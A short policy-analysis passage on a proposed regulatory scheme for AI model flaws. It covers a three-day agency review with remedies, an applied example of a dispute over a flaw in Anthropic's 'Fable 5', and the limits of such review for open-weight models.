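Under Rasser's plan, the dispute in June between Anthropic and David Sacks over the flaw in Fable 5 would have been about which remedy in the plan's table applied. The agency would have had three days to choose, with incomplete evidence, and might have chosen wrongly. But it would already have tested the model, so it would not have had to rely on Amazon's or Anthropic's account. If it had agreed with Anthropic, the company could have repaired the flaw without taking the model away from every customer.

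The main drawback is that the model stays available during the three-day check. If the flaw is as serious as officials feared in June, attackers could do a lot of damage in that time. Congress could let the agency block the riskiest uses immediately, for up to 72 hours, while it checks the claim. Neither system could do much about a flaw discovered in an open-weight model after its release. For those models, only the review in February could help, and a Chinese developer with no business in the United States could ignore it.
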